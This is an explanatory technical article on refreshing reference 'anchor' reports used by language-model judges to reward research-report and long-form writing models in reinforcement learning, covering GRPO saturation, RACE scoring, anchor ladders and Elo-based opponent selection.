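# Refreshing reward anchors with outputs from the improving policy or stronger models

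## What is a reward anchor, and what does refreshing it mean?

A reward anchor is a text that a training system compares with each new output of a language model to decide the output's reward. Developers use anchors when there is no answer key. For example, a long research report has no single correct version, so a second language model compares the new report with an anchor, which is an existing report on the same question. Refreshing the anchor means replacing that existing report with a newer one, either during training or between rounds.

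Suppose the task is to compare the world's ten largest insurers on financing, growth and reputation. The model in training, called the policy, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Each attempt is called a rollout. The anchor is a report on the same insurers that another system or a person wrote beforehand. The judge, a language model with written instructions on what makes a report good, compares the two. A rollout that compares well with the anchor receives a high reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make similar reports more likely. The policy's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge rates the rollout above the anchor.

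Some developers don't use an anchor. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes training a report-writing model with a judge that sees only the question and the generated report, and grades the report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. But in early trials for *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks from domain experts, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) noticed that model judges tend to give uniformly high scores to reports graded alone, which hides real differences in quality. They then tested their own scoring method with and without a reference report, on 50 Chinese tasks that three experts each had also scored. The judge agreed with the experts on which of two reports was better 71.3% of the time with the reference, and 66.6% without it. The experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time, so a gain of about five points is useful, though modest.

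### From comparison to training signal

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: the model produces outputs, each output gets a number, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A common algorithm for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs. Each output then gets an advantage:

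advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as a comparison of multiple answers to a single question. Only differences within the group count, so if the judge gives every rollout the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. This state is called saturation.

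Preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It uses a simple classification loss and needs no sampling from the model during fine-tuning. An anchor can be one of the two answers. A judge compares it with the policy's answer, and the winner becomes the chosen answer and the loser the rejected one. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained is also the judge.

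### Two ways to compute the reward

In the simpler reward, from *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) give a rollout 1 if the judge prefers it to the anchor, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Their tasks were long-form writing, not cited research reports, but the rule doesn't depend on the kind of text. They always show the judge the policy's text second so that it has to win from the worse position, since language-model judges tend to favour whichever text comes first.

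The average of this reward can be calculated from published win, tie and loss rates. In *FS-Researcher*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report results on DeepConsult, a benchmark of business research questions. Their system, running on GPT-5, won 73.28% of its comparisons, tied 18.97% and lost 7.76%. If those verdicts had been training rewards, the mean would have been 0.7328 + 0.5 × 0.1897, or about 0.83. OpenAI's Deep Research has 100% ties in the same table, as expected, since its own reports serve as the anchor. Its mean reward would have been 0.5.

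Du and colleagues use a finer measure, RACE, the scoring method of DeepResearch Bench. The judge first decides how much each of four dimensions (comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability) should weigh for the task at hand, and writes specific criteria under each. It then reads the target report and the reference report together and scores both on every criterion. Weighted sums give one total per report, S(target) and S(reference), and the final score is

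RACE = S(target) / (S(target) + S(reference))

A score of 0.5 means parity. In an invented example with marks out of ten and weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a rollout with marks of 8, 9, 8 and 7 totals 8.3, and a reference with 8, 7, 8 and 8 totals 7.6. The rollout's score is its share of the combined total, 8.3 / 15.9, or 0.522. Published scores multiply this by 100. In September 2026 the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reported 55.25 for its system, which is 5.25 points above parity and corresponds to a total roughly 23% above the reference's.

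RACE is a benchmark score, but the same ratio can also be used as a training reward. The table below scores four hypothetical rollouts with both rewards, then applies GRPO. The anchor's total score is 7.6, and the judge's win/tie/loss verdicts are consistent with the totals.

| Rollout | Judge's total | Win/tie/loss reward | Advantage | RACE ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.522 | 1.15 |
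| B | 8.0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.513 | 0.58 |
| C | 7.6 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.500 | −0.22 |
| D | 7.0 | 0 | −1.51 | 0.479 | −1.51 |

The win/tie/loss reward is the same for A and B because both beat the anchor. The ratio differs between them, and its small numerical range doesn't matter because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

Refreshing the anchor with a report that totals 8.3 changes the win/tie/loss rewards to 0.5 for A and 0 for B, C and D. These rewards now distinguish A from B but no longer distinguish C from D. The ratio rewards all fall, but their advantages change by less than 0.01. In theory, then, a refresh moves a threshold under the win/tie/loss reward and has almost no effect under the ratio reward.

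That last result assumes that the judge would give the four rollouts the same scores whichever report they were compared with. Du and colleagues found that scores bunched together when reports were judged in isolation, which suggests that the scores would change. Comparison with a stronger report may well reveal weaknesses that comparison with a weaker one would not, and under a ratio reward this is probably the main way a refresh could matter.

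### Where anchors come from

Experts can write anchors, but the work takes a lot of time. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, expert review of the criteria for DeepResearch Bench II, a successor benchmark, took more than 400 hours. Those 9,430 pass-or-fail criteria, drawn from expert-written articles, cover 132 tasks, and training sets usually need many more prompts. Using a reference answer already in the dataset takes less work. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) adds such an answer to the GRPO group as an extra member, which raises the group's mean and so lowers the advantage of trivial outputs.

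Stronger models are the usual substitute for experts as a source of anchors. For each writing instruction, Lei and colleagues collected answers from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, all generally more capable than the 7-billion-parameter class of model they were training. They also kept an answer from the policy before reinforcement learning, so that the model could beat its first anchor. Earlier policies are a second source of anchors, and their answers take almost no extra work to collect.

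The current policy can also supply the comparison. One of the baselines in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a study of deep research reports, compares the rollouts for a query with one another and uses each rollout's win rate as its reward. This design has no separate anchor, because each report serves as an anchor for the others in its group. Every win is another rollout's loss, so if ties count as half a win, the average reward in a group is always 0.5, regardless of the reports' quality. The reward can therefore be used to rank reports within a group, but not to measure whether the policy has improved over time.

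DeepResearch Bench belongs with the stronger-model anchors. Experts wrote its tasks, but Du and colleagues state that they selected the references from reports by Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, as it was available in April 2025. *VeriTrace* (2026) nevertheless describes the references as expert reports. They have not changed since April 2025. The LongCat evaluation of September 2026 still used them, so it compared newer systems with a product that had led the field almost a year and a half earlier.

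A developer can also use its own system's reports as references. *AgentDisCo* (2026) releases a new set of queries for evaluation by RACE, with AgentDisCo's own outputs as the reference reports. This is evaluation, not training, but as when a policy supplies its own anchors, the system's habits become part of the standard that reports are judged against.

### Anchor, reference policy and judge

This literature uses "reference" for both the anchor, which is a text, and the reference policy, which is a model used to keep the policy being trained from drifting too far. GRPO normally subtracts a KL divergence penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the reference policy is typically the initial base model or its fine-tuned version, and *GRPO Training Dynamics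 for Small Language Models* (2026) likewise fixes it at the model's starting point. Some researchers omit the penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

One system can contain both a reference policy and a reference answer. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent with a KL penalty towards a reference policy, and its judge receives the question, the agent's output and a reference answer. A developer could replace either reference without changing the other. Replacing the policy gives the model more room to move away from where it began, while replacing the answer changes what the reward favours. The phrase "updating the reference" in a paper can refer to either change.

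The judge can also change, and on DeepResearch Bench it has, while the anchors have stayed the same. Du and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge in 2025, after it agreed best with human experts among the four models they compared. By May 2026 the official judge was GPT-5.5, according to *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), and the LongCat evaluation also used GPT-5.5.

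*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that ran three judges over the same 80 reports on twenty queries, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. DeepSeek's model ranked the systems in the same order as GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved LongCat above the OpenAI and Claude systems and scored reports 4.42 points higher on average. Twenty queries is a small sample, and CompareDR does not use RACE. Still, it would be rash to attribute the whole difference between a RACE score from 2025 and one from late 2026 to better reports. Likewise, when the judge changes together with the anchor during a training run, a jump in win rate has two possible causes.

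### A stronger signal or a lost standard

As the table shows, once a policy beats its anchor on nearly every rollout, a win/tie/loss reward no longer distinguishes good reports from better ones. Refreshing with a stronger anchor can restore that distinction. The argument against refreshing is that a comparison can miss errors the rollout and the anchor share. If both give the same wrong premium income for the third-largest insurer, neither is penalized unless the judge checks the figure. An anchor from last week's policy will share many of the current policy's errors, whereas one from outside the training loop will often have different errors.

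The fixed anchor is also an imperfect standard. In a citation test separate from RACE, Du and colleagues had a model fetch each cited page and check whether it supported the statement. For Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, the product behind the reference reports, 81.4% of statements passed. RACE would not have caught the failures, because its first step removes citation formatting from the reports and its judge never opens the sources. Other products have similar problems. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) examined about 1,000 reports from a range of research systems and traced over 39% of the failures to the writing stage, notably to unsupported content that looked professional.

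The anchor may also not be fully independent of the judge. In the original DeepResearch Bench set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged reports against references from a research product built on the same model. Lei and colleagues used Qwen-Plus as both the judge and one of the anchor writers. In such cases, the same blind spots can affect both the anchor and the judgment.

A fixed anchor gives a comparison point that the policy did not produce and cannot change, though the anchor may contain errors. A refresh from a stronger model keeps that independence, at least until the policy catches up with the stronger model. A refresh from the policy's own output does not, which leaves only the judge and any checks independent of both the policy and the judge, such as source verification or expert review, to keep the reports factual. The central question about refreshing is whether a newer anchor restores the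 training signal, removes an outside standard, or does both.

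## When does a fixed reference report stop giving a useful training signal?

An anchor is useful in training only while some rollouts do better against it than others. Under a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, this depends mainly on p, the probability that the judge prefers a rollout to the anchor. Suppose the policy writes G rollouts for a prompt, and each wins with probability p regardless of how the others do. All of them win with probability p^G, and all of them lose with probability (1 − p)^G. In both cases every rollout gets the same reward, so the share of saturated groups is

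P(saturated) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Win probability p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

With eight rollouts and an evenly matched anchor, fewer than one group in a hundred saturates. At a win probability of 95% or 5%, about two-thirds do, so an anchor can be too strong as well as too weak. A veteran analyst's report on the ten insurers might beat all eight reports from a weak policy, even if one is clearly better than the other seven, and GRPO would get no training signal from the difference. A much improved policy might beat the same report eight times out of eight, which would also give no signal.

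Going from 8 to 16 rollouts per group at p = 0.95 cuts the saturated share from 66% to 44%, but each extra rollout is a full research session, which takes a lot of compute. In one comparison, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* allowed up to 500 searches and 500 page reads per task.

The average win rate can make the problem look smaller than it is, because a group's chance of saturating depends on the win rate p for its own prompt. If p is 0.75 on every prompt, 10% of groups of eight saturate. If p is 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.51 on the other half, the average is still 0.75, but 47% saturate. The expected share of saturated groups is convex in p, so for a given average, any spread between prompts raises it. Win rates probably vary a lot across research prompts, since the same source of anchors may handle one topic well and another badly.

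Judge errors lower the saturated share without adding useful signal. Suppose every rollout is better than the anchor, but the judge picks the wrong winner 5% of the time. A third of the groups of eight then contain at least one loss, all of them mistaken. In a group with one such loss, GRPO gives the misjudged rollout an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven +0.38, so the policy learns to avoid whatever the misjudged report did. Real judges disagree with people far more often than 5% of the time. Lei and colleagues measured 75% agreement between human judges and Qwen-Plus, the judge in their writing experiments, although some of that disagreement is presumably a matter of taste.

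Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested how much GRPO can learn from saturated prompts. They collected about 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, and trained two small Qwen models only on these. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score across eight benchmarks rose from 28.15 to 28.93, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 35.76 to 38.74. The larger model's gain is more than the theory suggests. One likely reason is that eight correct attempts don't prove that a model always solves a problem. A problem it solves 95% of the time passes this filter two times in three, and can still produce a failure during training.

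They also tried to restore contrast within the groups. Having the policy write two deliberately wrong solutions per group raised the smaller model's average to 31.53 and the larger model's to 41.22. Adding three fictitious zero rewards to the advantage calculation, which gives every correct solution a positive advantage, brought the smaller model to 30.70 but left the larger one at 35.87, almost where it had started. Non-zero advantages are evidently not enough. Mathematics problems have checkable answers and research reports mostly don't, so this result applies to reports only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a refresh that turns wins into losses should help only when the losing reports are actually worse.

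### The RACE ratio has no threshold

The RACE ratio, s / (s + r) for a rollout with total s and a reference with total r, instead rises smoothly with s for any fixed r. The table shows scores for three rollouts against a reference of similar quality (r = 8) and a reference with half that total (r = 4).

| Rollout's total | Ratio, r = 8 | Advantage | Ratio, r = 4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
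| 7.6 | 0.487 | −1.235 | 0.655 | −1.238 |
| 8.0 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.667 | 0.027 |
| 8.4 | 0.512 | 1.214 | 0.677 | 1.211 |

A win/tie/loss reward would give these rollouts 0, 0.5 and 1 against the stronger reference, but against the weaker one it would saturate at 1 for all three and no longer distinguish them. Halving the reference's total raises each ratio by about 0.17 but changes each advantage by less than 0.01.

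The reason is the shape of the curve. If x is the ratio, one extra mark for the rollout raises it by roughly x(1 − x) / s. This slope is greatest at x = 0.5, where the two reports are level, and falls slowly on either side, so at x = 0.667 it is only 11% lower. Over the narrow range of a single group, the curve is also nearly a straight line. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any shift or stretch of a straight line. A training algorithm that skipped the division would not cancel the 11% difference in slope, but that difference is small.

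Under a ratio reward, then, a refresh matters mainly if the new reference changes the judge's marks. Du and colleagues found that swapping the positions of the two reports lowered the judge's agreement with experts by almost two points, which is some evidence that the marks depend on how the reference is presented. But none of their variants used a weaker or stronger reference, so they didn't test the kind of change a refresh would make.

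A ratio reward can also fail less visibly. Suppose a very weak reference makes every rollout look excellent, and the judge gives them 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1. The advantages are then −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. Because GRPO rescales the rewards by their spread, a lead of 0.1 now gets a larger advantage than a lead of 0.4 did in the table, even if the 0.1 is only noise in the judge's scoring. A saturated win/loss group contributes no training signal, and a developer can count such groups. With ratio rewards, a better check is to have the judge score the same reports twice and see whether the differences between rollouts exceed the differences between the judge's two scores for the same report.

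### Weak and strong anchors in long-form writing

Lei and colleagues tested anchor strength directly in long-form writing. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on writing examples, then trained it with win/tie/loss rewards against several sets of anchors, each fixed for the whole run. They scored the trained models on WritingBench, a benchmark of more than 1,200 writing tasks with a scoring model trained for it.

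| Anchors during training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 83.71 |
| The policy's own answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available answer for each prompt | 82.51 |

Training against the strongest anchors left the model 1.2 points below where it had started. Lei and colleagues attribute the results at both extremes to saturation. They argue that the policy soon beats its own old answers so often that it stops improving, while it beats the best answers so rarely that early training has few wins to learn from and becomes unstable.

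The account of the strong anchors is plausible. These experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average, so the p^G formula doesn't apply directly. But rare wins are a problem for PPO too. With one rollout for each of 32 prompts in a batch and a 5% chance of winning each, about one batch in five would contain no wins.

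Lei and colleagues' choice of prompts probably made things worse. They kept the prompts on which the best available answer outscored the policy's own by the widest margin, which raised the average margin from 3.64 to 9.16 points on a 100-point scale. The run with Qwen-Plus anchors used these prompts, and the others presumably did too. On ordinary prompts, the best answers would have been easier to beat and might have done less damage.

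The results fit poorly with the idea that weak anchors saturate early. Training against the policy's own answers produced about 94% of the gain from Qwen-Plus anchors, and the gap of 0.18 points is smaller than the ±0.23 spread that Lei and colleagues give for the Qwen-Plus model. Early saturation should have left a larger gap. Perhaps saturation came late in the roughly 400 training steps, after most of the available improvement. The order of presentation may also have delayed it, because the judge always saw the policy's text second and tended to favour the first, so the policy had to improve noticeably to beat its old answers.

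The policy's own answers also may not have been the weakest anchors. On WritingBench, Qwen-Plus scores 77.62, while the model it was helping to train scores 83.71. Qwen-Plus scores higher than that model on the study's other two writing benchmarks, so their order depends on who is scoring. Qwen-Plus was also the training judge. If it rates its own prose too highly, as language-model judges often do, its anchors were harder to beat than their quality would suggest.

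In a separate comparison from the same study, the trained model scored 84.50 when the judge graded each text alone, with no anchor. Having some anchor therefore added more than two points, using Qwen-Plus's answers instead of the policy's own made almost no difference, and using the best available answers lowered the score by about four and a half points. For this model, an anchor that was too strong reduced the score far more than one that was probably too weak.

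That result comes from one starting model and one benchmark. The published spreads also come from repeated evaluation of a trained model, not repeated training, so a second run with the strongest anchors might have turned out better. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about refreshing early with the strongest report available. Lei and colleagues address the problem by moving each prompt to a slightly stronger anchor only after the policy has beaten the current one. The case for small steps may be even stronger for research reports, because a group in which every rollout loses uses as many searches as one that provides a training signal.

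### Which anchors separate models best

Benchmark designers face a related problem when they rank many models by comparing each one with a single anchor model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user questions and creative writing. Five judge models compared every pair of answers to each prompt, making more than 850,000 comparisons. For each anchor, the researchers ranked the models using only their results against that anchor, then measured how well this ranking matched the one from all the pairs.

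Models ranked near the middle made the best anchors, and those at the top and bottom made the worst. Agreement between rankings was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, tau was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, which ranked near the middle. It was 0.818 with OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, and 0.827 with Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked near the bottom. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

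The explanation is essentially saturation. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so using it as the anchor on those prompts could not show which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the anchor on the same prompt. By this measure, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with the smaller o3 Mini, the best anchor. For two rollouts that each beat the anchor with probability p, the saturation formula gives the chance of different verdicts as 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p = 0.5. The study's figures can go higher because its judges also distinguished slight wins from clear ones.

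Uninformative comparisons greatly increase the number of prompts a benchmark needs. To detect that one model beats another 55% of the time, it needs about 617 prompts on which the two get different verdicts. That means roughly 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard has. Identifying the least informative anchors took only ten prompts and a handful of models.

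These results come from ranking finished models, not training one. Rollouts from a single policy probably differ from one another much less than 22 models from several developers do, so a training anchor may need to be closer in quality to the policy than a benchmark anchor does to the models it ranks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that which anchor counts as mid-quality depends on the models being compared, and that the anchor has to get better when they do. This supports refreshing the anchor as the policy improves during training.

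However, the study mainly measures anchors by how closely they recover the judge's own ranking from all pairs, so a better anchor also recovers more of the judge's mistakes. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, that ranking agreed only moderately with human votes, at 0.495.

### Have research systems passed their references?

At least one research system has outscored the April 2025 references on DeepResearch Bench, where 50 is parity. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 50.80 with an open Qwen model and 50.48 with Claude Sonnet 4, and states that it outperforms the reference answers. These scores are equivalent to marks only about 3% and 2% higher than the references'.

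It has since grown. On the official leaderboard of September 14, 2026, which the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces, ten of fourteen systems scored above 50. The top score was 55.99, equivalent to marks about 27% higher than the references'. Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, the product that wrote the references, scored 49.98, almost exactly the 50 expected when a system is compared with itself. Researchers still report RACE scores, as in *Web$hell* (October 2026), a study of how agents access the web.

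The scale makes gaps look smaller than they are. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which evaluates models that score research reports, gives two example reports with comprehensiveness scores of 53.56 and 45.23. The scores differ by about eight points, but the first report's marks are 15% higher than its reference's and the second's are 17% lower.

Switching the judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 explains only a little of the rise. The Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Grok research products appear in both the original 2025 results from Du and colleagues and the 2026 leaderboard, where their scores are 0.8 to 1.1 points higher. If the leaderboard rescored the same reports, the new judge adds about one point, and most of the current lead comes from better systems, or at least from systems whose reports language-model judges score higher.

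The effect on training depends on the type of reward. Suppose the judge gives the references an average of 7 out of 10. The leading system would then average about 8.9, and one of its rollouts would have to score nearly two points below that average to lose. For a policy that good, a win/loss reward against these references would probably saturate on most prompts. A ratio reward would hardly be affected, since at a score of 0.56 the curve's slope is still within 2% of its maximum.

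Published averages aren't enough to determine how many groups would saturate. Suppose a system wins 73% of its comparisons with a fixed reference, ties 19% and loses 8%. If those odds applied to every query, about 8% of groups would saturate, with all eight rollouts getting the same verdict. If the system always won on some queries, always tied on others and always lost on the rest, every group would saturate. Repeated rollouts on the same queries would be needed to show which case is closer to what happens.

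A system can surpass a reference and still have much to learn. LongCat's system scored 55.25 on DeepResearch Bench, where 50 means parity with the reference reports, but it met only 51.35% of the criteria on DeepResearch Bench II, which are drawn from articles by experts. The two benchmarks use different but similar tasks. Even on DeepResearch Bench, the system's readability score was 49.96, marginally below parity.

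Progress can also show up on one benchmark but not the other. In the LongCat evaluation, Google's newer research product, running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 50.21 on DeepResearch Bench, practically level with the April 2025 reports. On DeepResearch Bench II it scored 46.72, well ahead of the 39.98 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Perhaps the newer product finds more of the required facts without writing reports that look better to a judge. If so, a policy trained only against the old references would have earned little reward for the same improvement.

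## How are references replaced with outputs of stronger models?

A developer can prepare several anchors of rising quality for each prompt and have the policy beat them in turn. Lei and colleagues' version, Dynamic Reference Scheduling, refreshes anchors separately for each prompt, so a prompt on which the policy does well soon gets a harder anchor, while a difficult prompt keeps its first one.

### A ladder of anchors for each prompt

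Before training begins, a scoring model grades five answers to each prompt, one from the initial policy and one each from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. It scores each answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria generated for that prompt, and the answers are ranked from weakest to strongest by their average score.

Each prompt starts with its weakest answer as the anchor. At every training step the policy writes one answer to each of 32 prompts, and Qwen-Plus compares each answer with that prompt's current anchor. The rewards update the policy. Each prompt whose new answer won then moves to its next anchor, and prompts with a tie or a loss keep their current one.

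The table follows one prompt through three promotions. The case is invented and treats the comparison of ten insurers as a writing prompt. The order of the anchors is also invented, since each prompt has its own order.

| Attempt | Current anchor | Verdict | Reward | Next anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial policy | Loss | 0 | Initial policy |
| 2 | Initial policy | Win | 1 | Qwen-Plus |
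| 3 | Qwen-Plus | Tie | 0.5 | Qwen-Plus |
| 4 | Qwen-Plus | Win | 1 | GPT-4o |
| 5 | GPT-4o | Loss | 0 | GPT-4o |
| 6 | GPT-4o | Loss | 0 | GPT-4o |
| 7 | GPT-4o | Win | 1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 8 | DeepSeek-R1 | Loss | 0 | DeepSeek-R1 |

Lei and colleagues selected 1,500 prompts from each of two datasets. A run of 400 steps produces 12,800 answers, an average of 8.5 attempts per prompt if the run uses one dataset and 4.3 if it uses both.

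To test the schedule, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model three ways: with anchors of mixed quality in no particular order, with a static schedule that splits the training set into two parts with anchors of different quality, and with the dynamic schedule. They averaged the results over three writing benchmarks.

| Training | WritingBench | Creative-Writing-Bench | LongBench-Write | Average |
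|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 | 70.24 | 92.56 | 82.17 ± 0.10 |
| No schedule | 86.51 | 71.47 | 92.26 | 83.41 ± 0.23 |
| Static schedule | 86.40 | 72.84 | 92.26 | 83.83 ± 0.54 |
| Dynamic schedule | 87.23 | 73.19 | 93.06 | 84.49 ± 0.37 |

The dynamic schedule accounts for 1.08 points of the 2.32-point gain, and reinforcement learning without a schedule accounts for the rest. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations over three evaluations. If so, the 1.08 points have a standard error of about 0.25, and evaluation noise is unlikely to explain them. The dynamic schedule's lead over the static one is 0.66 points with a standard error of about 0.38, so it could be chance. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs, so a second run of each schedule might have changed their ranking.

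A well-chosen fixed anchor does almost as well as the dynamic schedule, at least on WritingBench, where the run with fixed Qwen-Plus anchors finished only 0.25 points lower. But the strongest fixed anchors made the model worse, so the schedule's main practical benefit may be that the developer doesn't have to know beforehand which anchor suits the policy.

Human annotators also preferred the trained models' answers to those the same models gave before reinforcement learning. On 100 prompts, wins exceeded losses by 20 percentage points for one base model and 26 for the other. The sampling error on such a margin can be almost 20 points, so the smaller result only just rules out chance. This comparison supports the training method as a whole but doesn't test the schedule, because the annotators didn't see answers from a model trained without one.

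Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the training judge barely changed the average, from 84.49 to 84.30. This is reassuring because Qwen-Plus had been judging comparisons with its own answers. However, DeepSeek-V3 isn't fully independent of the anchors either, since R1, which also wrote some of them, was built on the V3 base model.

The anchors cost about $609 in one-time fees, including $376 for Claude 3.7. Each training run costs about $54 in judge fees and takes 24 hours on eight GPUs. Anchors for research reports would cost more, because each requires a research session with searches and page reads.

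### One win promotes and nothing demotes

A policy that beats an anchor with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to win once. If the policy truly wins 20% of the time, the prompt moves up after five attempts on average and has an 83% chance of moving up within eight. Wins caused by judge errors also count. If the policy's answer is always worse but the judge wrongly picks it one time in ten, the prompt still has a 57% chance of moving up within eight attempts.

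The rule never moves a prompt back to a weaker anchor, so a lucky win early in training can leave it with one that is too strong until the policy catches up. The policy also makes most of its attempts against anchors it usually loses to. Suppose its chances of beating the first four anchors are 60%, 40%, 30% and 20%. It then needs an average of 1.7, 2.5, 3.3 and 5 attempts to pass them, or 12.5 attempts for four wins, a win rate of 32%. These chances rise as the policy improves during training, but the win rate still tends to settle below 50%, the rate at which a win/loss comparison provides the most information.

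The published algorithm has the policy write one answer per prompt at each step, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers. If each answer has a p = 0.2 chance of beating the reference, 83% of groups of eight would contain at least one win, so replacing the reference after any win would move most prompts to stronger references too quickly. A developer using GRPO would need a stricter rule, such as a minimum win rate within the group. Lei and colleagues did train one model with GRPO, and its average of 84.51 matched the PPO result.

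The list of anchors is also finite. Once the policy beats the fifth anchor on a prompt, no anchor is left to replace it, and saturation returns as with any fixed anchor. Probably few prompts reached that point in these experiments, since it takes four wins just to get to the fifth anchor. A longer run or a stronger policy would reach it.

A rating system can make the comparison easier again when the policy struggles. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with GRPO against three other Qwen models. They gave each model an Elo rating, the measure chess players use, in which a larger difference implies a more one-sided contest. The policy started at 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. For each prompt, the system draws an opponent M with probability proportional to

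exp(−|R(policy) − R(M)| / T)

where R is the rating and T controls how strongly the draw favours close matches. At T = 200, one of the settings in the study, the policy initially meets the three opponents 79%, 18% and 4% of the time. If its rating climbs to 1700, the shares become 15%, 69% and 15%. Losses lower the rating and bring the easier opponents back. The researchers generated all the opponents' answers before training, so switching between them costs nothing.

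The results below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, after 500 training steps. The length-controlled figure estimates what the win rate would be if response length didn't influence the judge.

| Opponent during training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.35% | 33.59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (rated 1400), fixed | 48.20% | 35.84% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (rated 1700), fixed | 51.18% | 35.55% |
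| Qwen3-8B (rated 2000), fixed | 46.46% | 34.26% |
| Chosen by rating | 51.18% | 38.03% |

Choosing opponents by rating tied with the best fixed opponent on the plain win rate and led by about 2.5 points after the length correction. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, it scored slightly below all three fixed opponents. As in the writing experiments, a changing opponent was about as good as the best fixed one, or a little better, and the developer didn't have to find the best fixed one by trial.

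The ratings' accuracy depends on initial guesses, because Zhao and colleagues set the opponents' ratings from model size and estimated ability, and the algorithm updates only the policy's rating. Qwen3-8B, the highest-rated of the three opponents, produced the smallest gains on AlpacaEval, either because it was too strong or because its rating was wrong.

### Adding newly released models

A developer can extend a ladder or a pool when a better model comes out. The new model answers the training prompts, and the developer grades the answers and adds them to the top of each list. Based on what the four existing models cost, the fees for one more model would be between $28 and $376 for the writing prompts above. Training runs of this size last a day or two and major releases are usually weeks or months apart, so the refresh would normally happen between runs.

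In *Arena Learning*, an early example of the idea, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model called WizardLM-β in three rounds. In each round, WizardLM-β and several other models answered new prompts, and a judge, Llama 3 70B, compared the answers. Where WizardLM-β lost, the winner's answer became an example to imitate or the chosen answer in a preference pair. The stronger model's output was therefore used as a training target as well as for comparison, whereas the anchors in Lei and colleagues' method are used only for comparison.

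The rating of the 7-billion-parameter version rose by 343 Elo points in the first round, 32 in the second and 28 in the third. At those ratings, each new version would be expected to beat the previous one about 88%, 55% and 54% of the time. A much larger version gained 429, 14 and 17 points. The first round had more room for improvement because the initial model had learned from only 10,000 conversations. Later rounds also added new prompts and repeated three kinds of training, so we can't attribute even the smaller gains to the opponents alone.

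Luo and colleagues wanted the model to keep up with the latest competitors, but they list the same three opponents for the whole 7-billion-parameter experiment. One of them, OpenChat-3.5, was rated 1045, while the policy was already at 1214 after the first round. With that gap, the policy should have won about 73% of the time, and a newer model would have been a more useful opponent.

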